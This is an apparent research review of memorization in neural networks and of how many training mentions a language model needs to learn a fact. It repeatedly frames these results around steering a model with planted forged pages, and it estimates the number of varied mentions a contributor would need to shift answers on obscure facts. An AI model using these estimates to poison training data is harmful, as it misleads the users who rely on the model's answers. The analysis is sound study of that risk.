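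In the Gaussian case, every feature is slightly informative and very noisy, so the learner can't rule any of them out. Averaging the examples makes each feature more reliable, so the learner can keep fewer of them. Feldman and colleagues show that a learner that averages n examples and keeps only about d/n features is still accurate, so the bound is close to the best possible for n up to about √d, or 100 in this example. They conclude that, in this range, only more data can reduce excess memorization without losing accuracy.

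In the sparse Boolean case, the table's figures for 10 and 100 examples are extrapolations, because the proof covers only n up to a small multiple of log d (about 9 here). The full lower bound also subtracts a term on the order of √d log d, or about 900 bits, so at this size it may guarantee nothing beyond the first example. For the Gaussian case, no known learner matches the bound when n is well above √d. In a third version, with yes/no features that each lean slightly towards the cluster's centre, excess memorization falls roughly as d/n at first. It almost vanishes once n exceeds about √d log d, because a majority vote on each feature then recovers the centre almost perfectly.

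### Many rare groups at once

Real data contain many subpopulations. Feldman and colleagues show that a nearly optimal learner must store roughly the sum of what each subpopulation would require on its own, so subpopulations with few examples contribute most.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally common clusters of the third kind, each with 10,000 yes/no features. With 10,000 training examples, about 3,700 clusters have exactly one example, and the rates above give a total of about 48 million bits, nearly half the size of the data. With 92,000 examples, a typical cluster has about nine examples, and only about nine clusters have exactly one. A bound that counted only these singletons would require about 90,000 bits. The newer bound requires about 12 million bits, because each cluster with nine examples still needs more than 1,000 bits. The 12 million bits are a quarter of the earlier total and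 just over 1% of the larger data set.

In this example, the number of clusters stays fixed as the data grow. In a long-tailed collection, more data also add new kinds of cases, many of them with only a single example. A model may need to store less about any one heron species as photos of it accumulate, but the collection will still contain many species with only one photo.

The link to language models is an argument by analogy. Feldman and colleagues point out that a language model also classifies, since it predicts the next word or word fragment from the text so far. Its internal representations tend to place similar texts close together, which produces clusters, many of them rare. It is unknown whether those clusters behave more like the Gaussian case or the sparse Boolean one, and ten examples help much more in one case than in the other.

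### Stored bits and steering

The number of bits a model stores about a training example is a measure of privacy risk. If a model keeps details of a medical record, someone may be able to extract them, even if they are irrelevant to any diagnosis. Brown and colleagues note that the details an accurate learner must keep are often the most sensitive, since they come from unusual examples in small groups.

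Steering a model only requires changing its answer. One date out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so a model could store nothing else from a forged obituary and still give the forger's date. Compressing a model until it stores very little about each page would not prevent steering.

A model may also have to store a lot of detail even when label memorization is low. In the Gaussian task, one example is enough for an error rate of 1%. With ten examples, deleting any one of them would hardly change an accurate learner's answers, so label memorization is close to zero, but the model must still store about 1,000 bits of irrelevant detail. Storage falls gradually as examples are added, while dependence on any single correctly labeled example can disappear as soon as there is a second.

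These bounds therefore support the argument about steering only indirectly. They show that a learner with one example often can't tell which of the example's details are useful or which of its statements are wrong, so it has to rely on all of them. Whoever supplies the example chooses those details. But the theorems measure how much information a model keeps about honest random data, not how far a contributor could move an answer by choosing an example on purpose.

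### Reusing rare features

Storing rare details can be more useful than these bounds suggest, because a model may combine them. For the linear model described earlier, Zhou and colleagues also prove that if labels are noiseless and feature frequencies fall steeply enough, the learner recovers all but a vanishing share of the features that appear at least once in the data. Its error on any combination of the recovered features then has the same upper bound as its error on ordinary test cases. If the i-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to 1/i², quadrupling the data roughly halves this bound.

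In the digit-adding experiments, networks that processed each image separately were also accurate on unseen combinations containing a 9, the rarest digit, if they had seen each digit often enough.

### When a learner can avoid memorizing

A result in stochastic convex optimization, the setting with bowl-shaped functions mentioned earlier, seems to conflict with these bounds. In a typical problem, each example is a vector, and the learner must find a vector of length at most 1 that points as nearly as possible in the average direction of the data. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that accurate learners for some such problems must reveal much of their training data. They constructed an attacker that looks at the trained model and identifies a significant fraction of its training examples.

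*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* answers this by disguising the model. It projects the learner's vector onto a small number of random directions, adds noise, and maps the result back to the original space. An attacker who identifies a constant fraction of the training examples must then wrongly flag other examples at least as often. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* strengthens this result by showing that an attacker who flags 30% of the training examples must, with about the same probability, flag nearly 30% of examples not used in training.

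The two results are compatible because the disguised vector exceeds the length limit that Attias and colleagues assumed. With 100 examples, their hard case has on the order of 460 million dimensions, which the disguise reduces to about 2,300. Mapping back to the original dimensions gives a vector about 450 times as long as the original, mostly because of random components that hide the training data.

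The claim that the disguised model performs comparably also needs qualification. The main theorem compares generalization error, the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data, and a poor model can have a small gap. A separate theorem shows that the loss on new data stays close to the original, but its choice of projection depends on the data distribution, which a learner doesn't normally know.

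The result has little bearing on rare facts. The attacker tries to learn one bit about each example, whether it was in the training data, while Brown and colleagues count up to d bits per example. Every example in the optimization problem also helps to estimate the same average direction, so the learner can still find that direction after blurring individual examples. Blurring would not work for a rare fact like the schoolteacher's birthday.

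## What happens when memorized examples are removed from training

Feldman's theory predicts that a model will do worse on rare cases if its memorized examples are removed from training, and that many test cases will each depend on just one of those examples. Feldman and Zhang were the first to test this, using three collections of labelled images. Other researchers have since run similar tests on text. Some have also left the examples in the training data and tried to stop the model from memorizing them.

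### Estimating influence without millions of training runs

Training is random, so measuring one example's influence directly requires training many models with it and many without it. Estimating a probability with a standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 100 runs per example, or 5 million runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so about 70% of the models have any given photo in their training data. The photo's estimated influence on a test photo is the accuracy on that test photo of the models trained with the photo, minus the accuracy of the models trained without it. The same models can be used to estimate every training photo's influence, since each model leaves out a different random 30%. For ImageNet, they trained 2,000 models, of which about 1,400 include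 a given photo and 600 don't, which gives a standard error of at most about 0.024. They trained 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 and for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

### Results on images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed these images and retrained, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of images at random.

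That is a small difference for about 410,000 images. One reason is that some memorized images are mislabelled or unrecognizable, so removing them does not hurt a model. Another is that the random set also contains memorized images, about 130,000 if it matches the whole collection.

The retrained models also memorize other images. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack and found that previously safe examples became vulnerable. Whether a model memorizes an example depends on what else is in the data. If someone removes one of two similar heron photos, the other may become a singleton. The 3.4-point loss therefore comes from removing those particular images, and a model that memorized nothing could lose more.

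The pairs of training and test images are a more direct test of the theory, because they show where the benefit of memorizing goes.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one high-influence training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

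In all three datasets, close to 90% or more of the affected test images depend on a single training image. MNIST has few affected test images, as the theory predicts for a dataset with little variety and thousands of examples of each digit.

Feldman and Zhang then checked the CIFAR-100 pairs by removing all 964 of their training images, which make up less than 2% of the training data. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. In the published version of the paper, they compare this drop to the effect of removing 11,000 random images. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.4 of the 2.5 points lost. The 964 images therefore helped almost exclusively on the test images that the estimates had paired them with.

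This is strong evidence that neural networks depend on single examples, though the dependence is limited in these datasets. A drop of 27 points on 8.88% of the test set means that about 2.4% of all answers on CIFAR-100 depended on the removed images. If the average effect is similar on ImageNet, the figure there is below 1%. But CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and ImageNet has about 1,300, because the people who built them wanted every class well covered. Nobody ensures the same coverage for facts about obscure people, such as a schoolteacher's birthday, so the share of answers that depend on one source could be much higher for questions about them.

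Most memorized images had no visible effect on the test set. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had a memorization score above 0.25, and only 964 of them appear in the pairs. The other 95% may still be useful. The test set is a fifth of the size of the training set, so a subpopulation with one training image will have 0.2 test images on average, and most useful singletons will have no matching test image. The share of test images that depend on one training image doesn't have this problem, because a larger test set would contain more images that depend on one and more that don't.

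### Objections to the counts

**Near-duplicates across training and test sets.** CIFAR-100 contains many test images that are almost copies of training images. A model that memorizes a training photo of a heron can label a near-copy correctly without having learned to recognize herons in general. Becker and colleagues repeated their memorization penalty on a version of CIFAR-100 that replaces the duplicated test images with new ones. The penalty did less harm on this version, and they conclude that duplicates explain at least part of the benefit of memorization on the original. Most of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found were too weak to come from near-duplicates, so duplicates can explain only some of them. Duplicates are also less of a concern for facts, since someone who asks for a schoolteacher's birthday wants exactly the date given in the teacher's obituary.

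Removing an example has less effect when the training set contains near-duplicates of it, because the model can still learn from those. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained each further on a random half of a set of questions and answers. Most of the answers were unique, but 100 came in five versions that differed by a word or part of a word. An example's influence on itself, measured by how much better models predicted its text when they had trained on it, averaged 1.41 for unique answers and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers much more closely, with an average textual overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the unique ones.

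A model can strongly memorize what several examples have in common, such as a false claim posted on several pages, even when each example has little influence. For unique answers, the most influential example had on average nine times the influence of the second most influential. With near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3.

Training on 70% of the data makes rare cases rarer still, so a model can come to depend on a single example that it wouldn't need if it were trained on the full collection. Suppose there are two photos of a rare heron, and either is enough to raise accuracy on a test photo by 60 points. Removing one of them from the full collection changes nothing. In the experiment, each photo is missing from 30% of the training sets, and in those the other photo matters, so its estimated influence is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Both photos therefore exceed the cut-off of 0.15, and the test photo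 would count as having two influential training images instead of one. Thinning the data is thus more likely to inflate the count of 1,462 affected test images on ImageNet than the count of 1,298 with a single influential training image.

The cut-offs of 0.25 for memorization and 0.15 for influence are partly arbitrary. On ImageNet, an influence of 0.15 is about six standard errors above zero. Chance alone would hardly ever produce one, even among the 64 million pairs of training and test images from the same class, but it can raise a true influence of 0.13 above the cut-off. Feldman and Zhang repeated the selection on CIFAR-100 with two separate groups of 2,000 models. The resulting lists had 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs on each list were also on the other. The lists agreed much less at a cut-off of around 0.1, so a lower cut-off would add real pairs along with a lot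 of noise. The published counts therefore leave out test images on which one training image has a small but real effect.

Becker and colleagues argue that the memorization score measures how badly the rest of the data predicts an example's label, not whether the network has stored the example. On CIFAR-100, the score had a correlation of only 0.08 with how often their added component could recover an image's random label. Their objection to the word "memorization" is fair, but the score does measure the right thing for steering, because a contributor gains control over an answer only if the rest of the data doesn't already determine it.

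### Removing text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on three language tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. The memorized film-review sentences were unusual. Positive phrases made up 36% of the phrases in the most memorized tenth of negative sentences, compared with 23% in negative sentences overall. One of these memorized sentences praised a film's "tremendous promise" before listing its clichés.

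On all three tasks, removing the most memorized examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. For the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The test set has 1,821 sentences, so the difference is about 13 sentences.

This supports the theory only weakly, partly because 13 is a small number. Zheng and Jiang also used influence functions instead of retraining thousands of models. Influence functions estimate from a single trained model how its predictions would change if an example counted slightly less. To save computing time, they kept most of the network fixed and trained only its upper layers. Feldman and Zhang had tried a similar shortcut on CIFAR-100, retraining only the last layer, and found 38 memorized images instead of 18,099. Most of the memorization was in the earlier layers, which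 had already been trained on all the images. Zheng and Jiang's ranking did identify examples whose removal hurts performance, but it may have missed much of what the full network had memorized.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used the original estimator in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For each of three collections of about 2 million documents, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random 25% of the documents. They measured the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model predicted correctly in a document, and compared models trained with and without that document.

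A typical document in the validation set, which the models had not trained on, received almost no influence from any single training document. The few large influences came from nearly identical texts. The highest listed influence, 0.38, was between two copies of one news article whose web addresses differed only in "http" and "https". Two reports of the same ice hockey game that shared much of their wording had an influence of 0.07.

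The measure of influence is a poor one for facts, so these results don't show that single documents hardly matter to language models. Suppose a 400-token article mentions the schoolteacher's birthday in four tokens, and training on the obituary takes the model from always getting those four wrong to always getting them right. The obituary's influence on the article is then 4/400, or 0.01. Zhang and colleagues found no visible relationship between documents with influences below 0.02, so they would have missed it. Their models were also tiny by current standards, with about 112 million parameters, and were trained on the data 60 times, which encourages memorization.

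Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word after seeing the first half. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could do this for about 152,000 passages. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch.

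The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. The training data still contained near-duplicates of every completed passage that Liu and colleagues checked. When they deleted all text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a memorized passage, the completion rate fell to about 1%, and much of what the models still completed was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 74.4% of the passages without having seen them word for word.

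Deleting a document from the training data is often not enough to remove its content from a model. But the passages that survive deletion are common ones, such as famous quotations, and long-tail passages are rare. If an obituary has no near-duplicates, deleting it should also remove the person's birthday from the model.

### Suppressing memorization during training

Removing an example takes away everything a model could learn from it, whereas a model that can't memorize could still, in principle, learn what its examples have in common. Becker and colleagues tested this by applying the penalty described earlier to a network trained on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few training images. The network failed to learn the classes with fewer than about 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

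The result fits the theory's prediction that rare cases suffer most, but 80 images is far more than one. Feldman's argument is about what a learner must do with a single example of its kind, and doesn't imply that 50 photos of a species are useless without memorization. A person could surely learn to recognize a bird from 50 photos without remembering any of them. The threshold probably depends on the penalty and on this network, which was learning from scratch.

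The penalty may also lower accuracy for reasons other than suppressing memorization. On full ImageNet, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels at every pass through the data so that there was nothing to memorize, and a strong enough penalty still lowered accuracy. The penalty they used on ImageNet-LT was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on full ImageNet, although it was also the strength that worked best when 10% of the labels were wrong. The experiment is good evidence that suppressing memorization hurts small classes, but it gives only weak evidence about how small a class has to be for this to happen.

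With the penalty, memorization fell in every layer of a language model that sorted questions by topic, but accuracy on new questions did not improve.

### Suppressing memorization in a trained language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorization from language models after training. They measured how much changing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) in a given direction would raise its average error over 20 million tokens. A direction that helps the model recite one obituary greatly affects its error on that page but hardly affects its error on others, so the average effect is small. Directions used for grammar or common patterns have a larger average effect because they matter a little almost everywhere. They kept the directions with the largest average effect and deleted the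 rest.

The edited models recited far less of their training data. They also consistently got worse at answering factual questions from memory, but not at answering them from a text supplied with the question, and their general logical reasoning stayed about the same. This is what one would expect if a network stores facts in narrow parts that it uses for little else. But arithmetic also got worse, even though a model can work out sums from rules. The edit evidently removes specialized skills along with memorized text, so some of the lost accuracy on facts may not come from lost memorization.

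*Anchored Decoding* (2026) restricts a model's output without changing its weights. To reduce the risk of copying protected text, the method keeps the output of a 70-billion-parameter model close to that of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, which is less likely to have memorized rare material. A budget limits how far the large model's output may depart from the small model's. In tests on short biographies, a larger budget improved accuracy for everyone, but accuracy recovered much more slowly for rarely mentioned people than for frequently mentioned ones. It also levelled off much lower for rarely mentioned people, because the large model itself was unreliable about them.

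A more drastic option is to prevent the model from learning the facts at all. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the names of people, places and events in the training text with placeholders, so that a model can't connect any fact with a name. When someone asks a question, the system hides the names in the question and any accompanying documents, then restores them in the answer. A model that had learned nothing about the schoolteacher could not repeat a forged birthday from its training data, but it would need a document to find the real one, and the document's author could still mislead it.

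## How many mentions a language model needs to learn a fact

In Feldman's theory, the most accurate learner can learn a fact from a single example, but language models usually need more. When researchers add invented facts to the training text of small models, the models typically need tens or hundreds of mentions of a fact before they answer reliably. Larger models do better on rare facts, and the leading models of 2026 can answer most questions about obscure subjects without searching the web. Nobody outside the companies that built them can tell how many pages those answers are based on, because the training data are secret.

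### What counts as learning

A model trained on the schoolteacher's obituary might recite it when given the opening lines. It might complete the sentence "She was born on", if the obituary contains those words. Or it might answer a question phrased in words the obituary never uses, such as how old she was when she retired. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. People who ask questions mostly depend on the last one, since they rarely know the source's wording.

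In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) trained models on passages they had written about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. The models then had to complete a sentence from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, or a new sentence that combined information from several parts of the passage. Training helped most with the exact sentence, less with the paraphrase and least with the combination. The gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared when the models saw a differently worded version of the passage each time.

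A language model can learn a fact much better when its training examples word the fact in different ways. In an experiment described in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught 20 invented facts, one after another, to a model with 4 billion parameters. They then asked about the first 19 in several ways, including paraphrases and questions that required applying the fact. The model answered 2.9% correctly after training on repeated statements and 36.8% after training on varied examples. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites earlier work in which models could answer questions about a fact only if they had first seen it in several different sentences. Ten copies of one obituary therefore probably teach a model less about the schoolteacher than ten articles by different people would.

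### Counting mentions in real training data

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took thousands of trivia questions and counted the documents relevant to each one in the training data of several open models. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The rare questions were not simply harder, since people who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and models given the passage also did well on them.

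Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly either. In the image experiments, by contrast, accuracy fell sharply even on test photos that depended on a single training photo. One likely reason is that image models are usually trained on each photo many times, whereas this language model was trained on each document once.

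A document that mentions both Dante and Florence may not say that he was born there. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, only 33% contained the answer. Of ten relevant documents, perhaps three or four state the fact, which makes BLOOM's 25% accuracy at that count more impressive than it first appears, unless its correct answers were guesses.

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) improved the counting by labelling mentions of people, places and things throughout the English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team". They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on this text and tested the largest one every 20,000 steps. Over the course of training, that model learned about 8% of the facts that appeared in 1 to 10 passages, and forgot about 5% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. The wording of the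 passages may also matter, since among very frequent facts, the model did better on those whose passages tended to name both the subject and the answer instead of writing "he" or "the 47th president".

Some of the 8% may be lucky guesses, because the questions cover facts like a person's country or religion, which a model can often infer from a name.

Guessing is easier to see in Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), *From Data to Knowledge*. They trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and gave them multiple-choice questions. The models got 26–33% right for facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions and 79–89% for more common ones. Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers:

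probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of mentions, and α measures how quickly a model learns. For the best model, α is 0.12, and the curve gives an accuracy of 12% with no mentions, 19% with one, 34% with ten and 49% with a hundred. A rise of 7 points from a single sentence would be a substantial influence, but it is only a rough guess, because the formula can only produce a smooth curve and fits poorly for common facts. It predicts about 71% at 10,000 mentions, while the model got 85% right across all facts with more than 1,024 mentions.

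Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, looked for a minimum number of documents that must mention a fact for a model to know it. They tested OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in twelve languages. The probability of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents, with a correlation of 0.93. The best cut-off for English was 108 documents, which correctly sorted 82% of the facts into known and unknown. This is weaker evidence for a threshold than it seems, because the model got about 80% of the English facts right, so assuming that it knew all of them would have been almost as accurate.

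### Adding invented facts to the training text

Invented facts make it easier to measure how many mentions a model needs, because the model can't have learned them elsewhere and researchers know exactly how many times it has trained on them. Each time the model trains on a fact is called an exposure.

Chang and colleagues took partly trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued training them on ordinary text. They added a passage about each invented subject ten times, once every 100 steps. The probability the model gave the right words jumped after each exposure and then fell as training continued on other text, but the gains built up over the ten exposures. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model, but no larger late in training than early on.

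Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed down. If R is the fraction of the gain that remains, then between steps t₁ and t₂ after the last exposure

fall in R ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

where a is a constant. A model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Exact copies of a passage produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end of the experiment the two were about level.

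Chang and colleagues extend the fitted lines to hypothesize that a model can't learn a fact if the exposures are too far apart. If the gain from one exposure vanishes before the next arrives, the gains can't add up, however long training lasts. By this reasoning, a model that is trained on an obituary once, in the middle of training, may finish with no trace of it. Even before any forgetting, a single exposure may be too weak to change the model's answer. If it raises the probability of the right birthday from 1 in 365 to 1 in 50, a model that gives its most likely answer may still name another date.

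In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) show more clearly how many exposures a model needs to answer correctly. They invented 2,048 facts, for example that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks, and wrote 200 to 300 short texts about each in the style of blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. They mixed these into the training text of models with 360 million parameters and tested the models on multiple-choice questions in new wording. With no exposures, accuracy was about 34%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, steeply up to about 300, and levelled off at around 96% near 1,000. They note that this agrees with earlier work by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, whose models memorized artificial text almost perfectly after 1,000 exposures.

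When a model trained half on English and half on Arabic was asked a question in one language, an exposure in the other language counted only 0.9% as much as an exposure in the same language. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it counted 5.9% as much. These estimates are noisy, but they suggest that accurate Arabic pages about an obscure person would do little to counter a forged English page.

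The main experiments in that study used 0, 20, 100 and 1,000 exposures, so they give little information about the first few. Lu and Zhang (2026) covered that range in *What the Loss Curve Misses*. They invented biographies of 20,000 people, each appearing between 1 and 256 times in a billion tokens of mostly ordinary web text, and trained a model with about 42 million parameters. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. The prompts reused sentences from the training text, so recall with new wording would probably have required more exposures.

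Lu and Zhang trained a similar model only on biographies. It needed far fewer exposures, and its recall seems to have risen most steeply at around two to four. A small model can therefore learn a fact from a few mentions when it has little else to learn.

Training details that seem unrelated to facts can change these numbers. Lu and Zhang repeated the experiment with 4-bit arithmetic, which needs less computing power but is less precise. In the mixture with web text, the model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its average error on ordinary text rose by only about 2%. Developers who judge a training method by average error could lose many rare facts without noticing.

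### Why other text raises the number

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model may learn almost none of the facts in a dataset if that dataset makes up too small a share of its training text. In one experiment, biographies of 320,000 invented people made up 20% of the text. A model with 70 million parameters still had near-zero accuracy after about 3,000 exposures to each person. In another experiment, with a larger model and more people, raising the biographies' share from 30% to 40% increased accuracy from near zero to 80%.

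The small model had enough space for all the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store about two bits per parameter, which would give this one room for 140 million bits, or more than 400 per person. The five facts about each person would take well under 100 bits. Gu and colleagues argue that the space was better used for other things. They compare training to packing a bag of limited size, where each item has to be worth the space it takes up.

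Suppose a model has room for M bits, and its error on ordinary text falls with size as A/M^α. One more bit spent on ordinary text then lowers the error by Aα/M^(α+1). A bit spent on a fact that comes up with frequency f lowers it by about f. The model should therefore learn the fact only if

f > Aα / M^(α+1)

The threshold falls quickly as models grow. From the error on web text, Gu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.28, which predicts an exponent of 1.28. When they measured the threshold directly for models of different sizes, the exponent was 1.15. At that rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. They found a similar pattern in three families of published models, using Wikipedia page visits to estimate how often the facts appear.

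If learning a fact depends on how frequently it appears in the training text, 3,000 exposures in a large corpus can have less effect than 100 in a small one. The table compares the experiments by exposures per billion tokens of training text.

| Study | Parameters | Exposures | Tokens in training | Exposures per billion tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | about 3,000 | 512 billion | 6 | Almost nothing learned |
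| Lu and Zhang | 42 million | 8 or fewer | 1 billion | 8 or fewer | Rarely learned |
| Lu and Zhang | 42 million | 10 to 100 | 1 billion | 10 to 100 | Recall rises from 20% to 80% |
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million | 300 | 7.2 billion | 42 | Steep rise ends |
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million | 1,000 | 7.2 billion | 140 | Accuracy levels off |

There is no contradiction, then, in one model learning nothing from 3,000 exposures and another learning most of the facts from 100. The close agreement must be partly luck, since the models differ in size and the tests in difficulty. But it fits the forgetting that Chang and colleagues observed, because a lower frequency also means longer gaps between exposures.

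In an experiment by Gu and colleagues, a model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they deleted nearly half of the biographies and showed the model the rest more often, its accuracy rose to about 40%.

This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which puts no limit on how much the learner can store. A small model that doesn't memorize the obituary still loses some accuracy, but using that capacity elsewhere reduces its error more. This tradeoff matters less as models grow, so larger models should behave more like the learner in the theorem.

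### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Language models tend to seem slower to learn facts in studies of real training data than in experiments with invented facts. BLOOM needed 10,000 relevant documents to get past 55%, while a far smaller model reached about 96% after 1,000 exposures. Gaber and colleagues suggest that the studies of real data count documents that mention a person without stating the fact. A hand check by Kandpal and colleagues supports this explanation, but the overcounting they found could account for only about a threefold difference.

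Differences between the experiments probably explain more. BLOOM had to produce an answer that matched the reference exactly, whereas the smaller model picked from four options. BLOOM's training data were also much larger, so the same number of documents made up a smaller share of them. The invented facts appeared in hundreds of different phrasings spread evenly through training, which is close to ideal for learning. Real mentions often come in bursts of near-identical copies, as when many newspapers print the same news agency story on the same day.

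The disagreement is reversed for the rarest facts, where Gottesman and colleagues found some learning from 1 to 10 mentions and Lu and Zhang found hardly any. Gottesman and colleagues' model was more than 20 times as large and trained only on Wikipedia, which has less irrelevant text than the web. Real facts are also easier to guess than invented ones because they are connected to each other. A model that knows a politician's party and home town can more easily guess the country, but it has no such clues to an invented person's employer.

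The evidence on model size is mixed as well. Gottesman and colleagues saw clear gains between 170 million and 1 billion parameters on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but little effect on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues, who also trained on Wikipedia, found that their larger models did better on rare facts and no better on common ones. The results may differ because models improve most on facts whose frequency is near their own threshold, and the two studies used different questions and counted mentions differently. Neither study tested a model close to the size of current ones.

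The number of times a fact appears in the training data predicts average learning across thousands of facts much better than it predicts whether a model will learn any particular fact. In experiments reported in *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents relevant to a specific fact made learning it more likely but did not guarantee it, and removing such documents did not always prevent it.

### What leading models know without searching

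In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that, on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the source. That forecast now looks far too pessimistic. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested 32 models, without search access, on 1,094 questions drawn from web pages that a standard quality filter would throw out. The three strongest, Kimi-K3, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5, failed outright on only 2–3% of the questions. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the failure rate fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion.

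Sources disagree on the answer to every one of the questions. Some pages, for instance, give Mother Teresa's birthday as 26 August and others as 27 August. The strongest models gave both accounts about half the time and only one in nearly all other cases. They were more likely to give both if the less common account appeared in more documents. A false claim on a few pages might therefore appear in an answer alongside the true one.

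However, these facts are less rare than the schoolteacher's birthday. The researchers kept a question only if they could confirm each account in independent public sources such as Wikipedia, so every account had at least two sources and probably many more. The results show that leading models know a lot about obscure subjects, but not that a model can learn a fact from a single page.

A model may be unable to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it given the text before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which gave the original answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without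 step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%.

Rare facts accounted for much of the gap between what the models stored and what they could recall. The share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure subjects, but the share recalled often differed by more than 25 points. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. In terms of Feldman's theory, these models have fitted many rare examples with weak coupling, and reasoning strengthens that coupling.

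Someone who writes a page to steer a model can therefore have an effect that ordinary questions don't reveal. The model might store a false birthday but recall it only when a question is phrased like the original page, or when it takes longer to think. Better reasoning would then increase the influence of text the model had already stored. But Wikipedia is a favourable case. Other sites copy it widely and developers tend to emphasise it in training, so a model may have seen a stored Wikipedia fact dozens of times.

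### How much influence one document has

In small models that train mostly on web text, a single mention of a fact has very little influence. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, recall rose by 60 points as exposures grew from about 10 to about 100. If recall rose evenly on a logarithmic scale of exposures, going from 10 to 11 added 2 or 3 points, and going from none to one added almost nothing. A contributor could steer such a model on an obscure fact with a hundred varied mentions, but not with one.

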